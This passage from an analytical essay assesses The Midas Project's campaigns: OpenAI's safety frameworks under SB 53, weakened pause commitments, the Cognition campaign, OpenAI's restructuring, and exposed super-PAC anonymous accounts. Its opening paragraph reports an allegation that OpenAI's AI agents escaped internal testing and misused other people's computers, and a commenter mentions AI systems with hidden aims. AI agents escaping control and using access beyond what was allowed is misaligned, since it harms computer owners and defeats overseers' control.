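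The complaint gives some support to the worry behind that claim. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI said afterwards that it needed better monitoring during internal testing. The Midas Project had complained in February about thin safeguards on models inside the company, and by July these looked like a real weakness, whether or not they had been illegal.

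OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is now its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as the company's own approach, including where it goes beyond legal requirements. An allegation like the one in February would therefore be harder to make, because breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would no longer clearly violate SB 53.

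The newer framework is also the basis for the group's September 2026 allegation that OpenAI released models without assigning them risk tiers. In it, OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set none for manipulation, where it described its approach as exploratory, so a missing manipulation tier would prove little. A missing tier for cyber offense would be harder to explain, because OpenAI defined three levels for it in detail.

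### Are companies free to change their policies?

The closest thing to a general defence of the companies is that they are entitled to revise a voluntary policy. OpenAI says it is "constantly refining" its framework. Companies wrote the early versions before anyone knew much about the models they would apply to, and a policy that nobody could correct would soon be useless. SB 53 also allows revisions, provided the company publishes the new version and explains the change.

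Johnston agrees with most of this. In February he complained that OpenAI had not followed its existing policy, but he accepted that the company could have changed that policy. He does not treat every Watchtower entry as a betrayal.

A promise to stop at some dangerous point is worth very little if the company can withdraw it before reaching that point. Johnston was once fairly optimistic that companies would keep their promises. In an online debate after the Seoul summit, he argued that they would struggle to abandon their safety policies without looking hypocritical and untrustworthy. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found that four leading companies had weakened their pause commitments, which suggests that the risk to their reputations has not held them back much. Axios reports that the panel called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they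 had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute is hardly neutral, but its panel used a separate process and reached results similar to The Midas Project's. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI and Mistral failed, which broadly matches the Seoul Tracker's results from 17 months earlier. The main exception is Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth.

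OpenAI's two frameworks show how a pause promise can lose force even if the company never withdraws it. The top cyber tier in the 2026 framework has nearly the same definition as the Critical level in the 2025 framework. In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the mitigations section of the 2026 framework, it promises only to hold back deployment if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI has not withdrawn the 2025 promise, but it does not seem to have included it in the 2026 framework, which California can enforce.

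## Do confrontational tactics help or harm AI safety?

Nobody has measured whether confrontational tactics help or harm AI safety. The Midas Project's first campaign mostly failed, but its investigations have done better. In 2026, one of them led a political group to admit that a contractor had been running anonymous accounts. Johnston worried that his work might turn AI companies' staff against safety. There is little sign of that so far, but nobody seems to have looked for it properly.

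### The campaign against Cognition

Johnston brought his method from animal advocacy. Campaigners press one company until it gives in, then use that win and the supporters it attracted to press a larger target. In the comments on his launch post, Johnston explained that animal groups started by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and worked up to McDonald's.

Johnston's first target was Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 and already valued at $2 billion. It makes Devin, a coding agent that can browse the web and write and run code on its own. The Midas Project could not find a safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not answer its emails. The group started a petition and urged the public to ask Cognition how it would make sure its product was safe. It wanted the company to publish a policy like those of the leading AI companies, based on testing for dangerous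 abilities.

Cognition responded by releasing an acceptable use policy. This fell far short of the demand, because it restricted what customers could do with the product but did not commit the company to testing anything. In its funding application later that year, The Midas Project conceded that the campaign had not yet been strong enough. Johnston also wrote that the group had no strong record of getting AI companies to change how they evaluate risks.

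Johnston explained that companies ignore a threat to their reputation until a campaign reaches a critical mass. The group was far from that point, since its online platform for activists had around 60 users. He said he would consider closing the group or changing its strategy if it did not get clear results.

The strategy had changed by 2025, when the group was concentrating on OpenAI, one of the biggest companies in the industry, without having won against a small one. Food campaigners could threaten a restaurant chain because they had already beaten others. The Midas Project had no such victories, so it relied on documents, the press and state officials.

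### Was it the right kind of pressure?

One commenter on the launch post thought Cognition hardly mattered because it built its product on other companies' models. The commenter expected much of the danger to come from those companies, especially if they sped up their research with AI systems that had hidden aims. The commenter also thought firms like Cognition would probably fade away or sell themselves to a larger company.

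Johnston mostly agreed about which companies mattered more, but replied that a new group had to start small because beating a bigger company probably takes more resources. He also said Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign. He was wrong about Cognition, or at least the company found that a token response was enough. Starting small also takes time, and he acknowledged that AI campaigners have less time than animal campaigners did.

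Another commenter doubted that AI companies care much about their public image. The commenter wrote that these companies probably worry more about regulation and losing employees to rivals, so a campaign should target staff, policymakers and investors. The commenter also thought that animal groups had influenced only companies that sell to consumers, whereas a coding agent is more of a business product.

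Johnston had good evidence on the last point. He said some of the animal groups' greatest successes were with catering firms, because a caterer loses a contract worth millions when a university or hospital switches to a competitor. When the commenter objected that the hospital was the real target in such cases, Johnston cited a database of animal welfare pledges that listed 586 from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the commenter conceded the point.

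That settled whether campaigners can influence business suppliers, but not whether AI companies fear bad publicity. Johnston called the advice about employees "well-taken", and later events support it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. They wanted OpenAI to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections) that OpenAI's president had helped fund. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group.

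Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argues that researchers have this kind of influence because they are scarce. If so, a campaign may achieve more by persuading a company's researchers than by persuading its customers, and it could do real damage by alienating those researchers.

### Could it backfire?

Johnston wrote in his funding application that the strongest argument against supporting him was probably the risk that his work would alienate AI companies' staff from safety, along with his weak record. The institutional funders who found the work too adversarial were particularly worried about legal and reputational risk. OpenAI's subpoenas later showed that they were right about the legal risk.

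The evidence about staff is anecdotal and mostly favours Johnston. Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI, his employer, over the subpoenas. After OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC, Transformer quoted Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at the company, as saying he was happy about the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the PAC. But both men already worked on safety or alignment, and an engineer who had quietly come to see safety advocates as the enemy would be much harder to find.

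The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader objection in 2022, before The Midas Project existed. In his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (excerpted in *Anthropic*, a page in an online index to his blog), he imagined safety advocates campaigning to shame AI companies, in the style of climate activists. He argued that this would most harm the companies most capable of feeling shame. At the time he thought those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had safety in their culture and took safety advocates seriously. Presumably, companies that cared less would then gain ground.

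Johnston's original plan largely avoided this problem. He wanted to expose the least responsible companies and make them catch up with the rest, which would have made the better companies look good by comparison. The Seoul Tracker can have the same effect because it grades all the companies. Alexander's objection applies better to the group's later focus on OpenAI, although anyone persuaded by *The OpenAI Files* would say that OpenAI no longer belongs on his list.

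A similar problem is that companies can be caught breaking promises only if the promises are precise. In February 2026, the group could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because OpenAI had published a detailed table of safeguards. A company that had published a page of vague assurances would have been much safer from such an accusation. These accusations therefore give companies a reason to keep their policies vague. The Tracker gives them the opposite incentive, since vague policies get poor grades.

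Campaigns can also go further than is good for society. In a footnote to his launch post, Johnston wrote that protests against nuclear energy and genetically modified crops had probably gone much too far. He doubted that AI safety advocates were making the same mistake, mostly because he considers AI uniquely dangerous, but he added that this could only be judged in hindsight. His reasoning will not reassure people who think AI is less dangerous than he does.

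### Johnston's case for watching

Johnston gave his fullest defence of this kind of work in 2024, in a reply to an Effective Altruism Forum post that called safety frameworks easy to discard. He gave two reasons why companies might find them hard to drop, apart from the embarrassment of breaking a promise. Large organisations can create teams and procedures more easily than they can change them. A company that has used its safety practices to sell a product or reassure investors might also face claims of deceptive advertising or even fraud if it abandons them. He cautioned that he was no expert on the legal point and had no examples.

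Johnston admitted that companies with poor policies, or none, had not yet faced any real public or political scrutiny, and said he was working to change that. His theory therefore depends on groups like his, because a broken promise does a company little harm unless somebody notices and tells the people whose opinion the company cares about. He made a related case in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, which covers why transparency matters while technical solutions remain elusive and how public pressure can work against much larger companies.

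AI companies had weakened their pause commitments by 2026 even though several groups were watching, which is evidence against the argument about embarrassment. The legal argument has held up better, since under SB 53 a company can break the law by violating its published framework, even if it misled no customer or investor.

### The restructuring as a test

Early in the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, Johnston set up an online form for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He reasoned that they were elected to protect the public interest but rarely heard from ordinary people, and he had found almost no earlier examples of such letter-writing. He thought scrutiny might significantly influence the terms of the restructuring, though he did not expect the attorneys general to block it.

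The outcome in October 2025 was close to his prediction. OpenAI got its for-profit company but had to accept about 20 conditions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general get regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. The nonprofit also got a larger stake than the 10–20% in the original proposal. However, the profit caps, which critics wanted to keep, are gone.

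It is impossible to say how much of this the group caused. Both attorneys general had already begun investigating when Johnston asked people to write to them. OpenAI had dropped its first plan a month before *The OpenAI Files* came out, so the dossier could not have caused that concession. Charitable foundations, former employees, other nonprofits and Musk's lawyers were also fighting the restructuring at the time, and the attorneys general had their own financial advisers.

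Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, credits public advocacy with encouraging the attorneys general to stand up to a wealthy opponent. He was one of the advocates, which gives him a reason to believe this, and he was talking about the whole effort, not The Midas Project in particular. The Midas Project's letters and dossier probably helped a little, but only the attorneys general could say how much.

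A later appointment gives some indirect evidence that publicity works. The October agreement required the nonprofit to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the appointment for coming only about six weeks before the deadline, and says the timing looked like a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, bad publicity may have helped put a safety expert on the board. OpenAI had to appoint somebody anyway, so the publicity can only have affected whom it chose and when.

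### The anonymous accounts

The group's role is much easier to see in its 2026 investigations of Leading the Future. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes Leading the Future as a pro-industry super PAC backed by technology executives and investors who want rapid AI development. By June, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given it $25 million, as had each of the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

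According to Obsolete, the PAC responded to Johnston's April report on Acutus by saying it had never heard of the site before the article. It said a vendor appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. So Johnston was right about a connection.

Johnston then worked with the journalist Taylor Lorenz to connect Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X: "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer", which seemed to belong to such a person. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the "John Doomer" account published a post showing an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of language for attacks on Altman.

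In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. This is probably the clearest result the group has had, because the admission responded directly to its reporting. It leaves some of the larger allegations open:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A vendor for Leading the Future used Acutus | The PAC said that this appeared to be the case |
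| A vendor for Build American AI ran anonymous accounts | Build American AI admitted it |
| The PAC's leaders ordered or knew about this work | Unproven; the PAC denied knowing about Acutus |
| OpenAI funded or directed the work | Unproven; OpenAI denies funding or directing the PAC |

Some of the group's allies have claimed more than the evidence shows. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states as fact that the PAC funded the accounts to push fake calls for violence. The money may well have come from the PAC's network, but nobody has shown that its leaders asked for the violent posts or knew about them. The newsletter also says that Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the PAC, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had amplified the network's content. That is embarrassing if true, but they could have shared the posts without knowing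 who wrote them.

The best evidence of a link to OpenAI came from Transformer. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told its reporter in a text message that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI also denied donating to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, but that would be an odd mistake for the head of the organisation to make.

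Outside observers were more cautious than Johnston about OpenAI's role. Landymore's *Pressing Matter*, in Futurism, called the links between Acutus and OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and the PAC might be telling the truth when they distanced themselves from the site, because this kind of political work passes through many separate firms, partly so that everyone can deny responsibility. This seems right, and it makes a denial from the top of such a network weak evidence either way.

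A reader of Model Republic, the group's newsletter, praised the Acutus article as thorough but thought Acutus was the largely inconsequential work of someone unprincipled and ignorant about journalism. The reader would have saved the effort for something worse, and wanted the author to explain who he was and who paid for his work. The article carries Johnston's name. But he wrote in it that the same political machine had targeted him personally through an anonymous account, so he was investigating people he believed were attacking him. This is a good reason to rely more on the admissions and the website's code than on his interpretation of them.

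In October 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Brockman would not fulfil his promises to the PAC after an intense backlash. He and his wife had pledged $50 million. The investigations may have contributed to his decision, but the PAC had also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and OpenAI employees had been complaining about the PAC since at least May.
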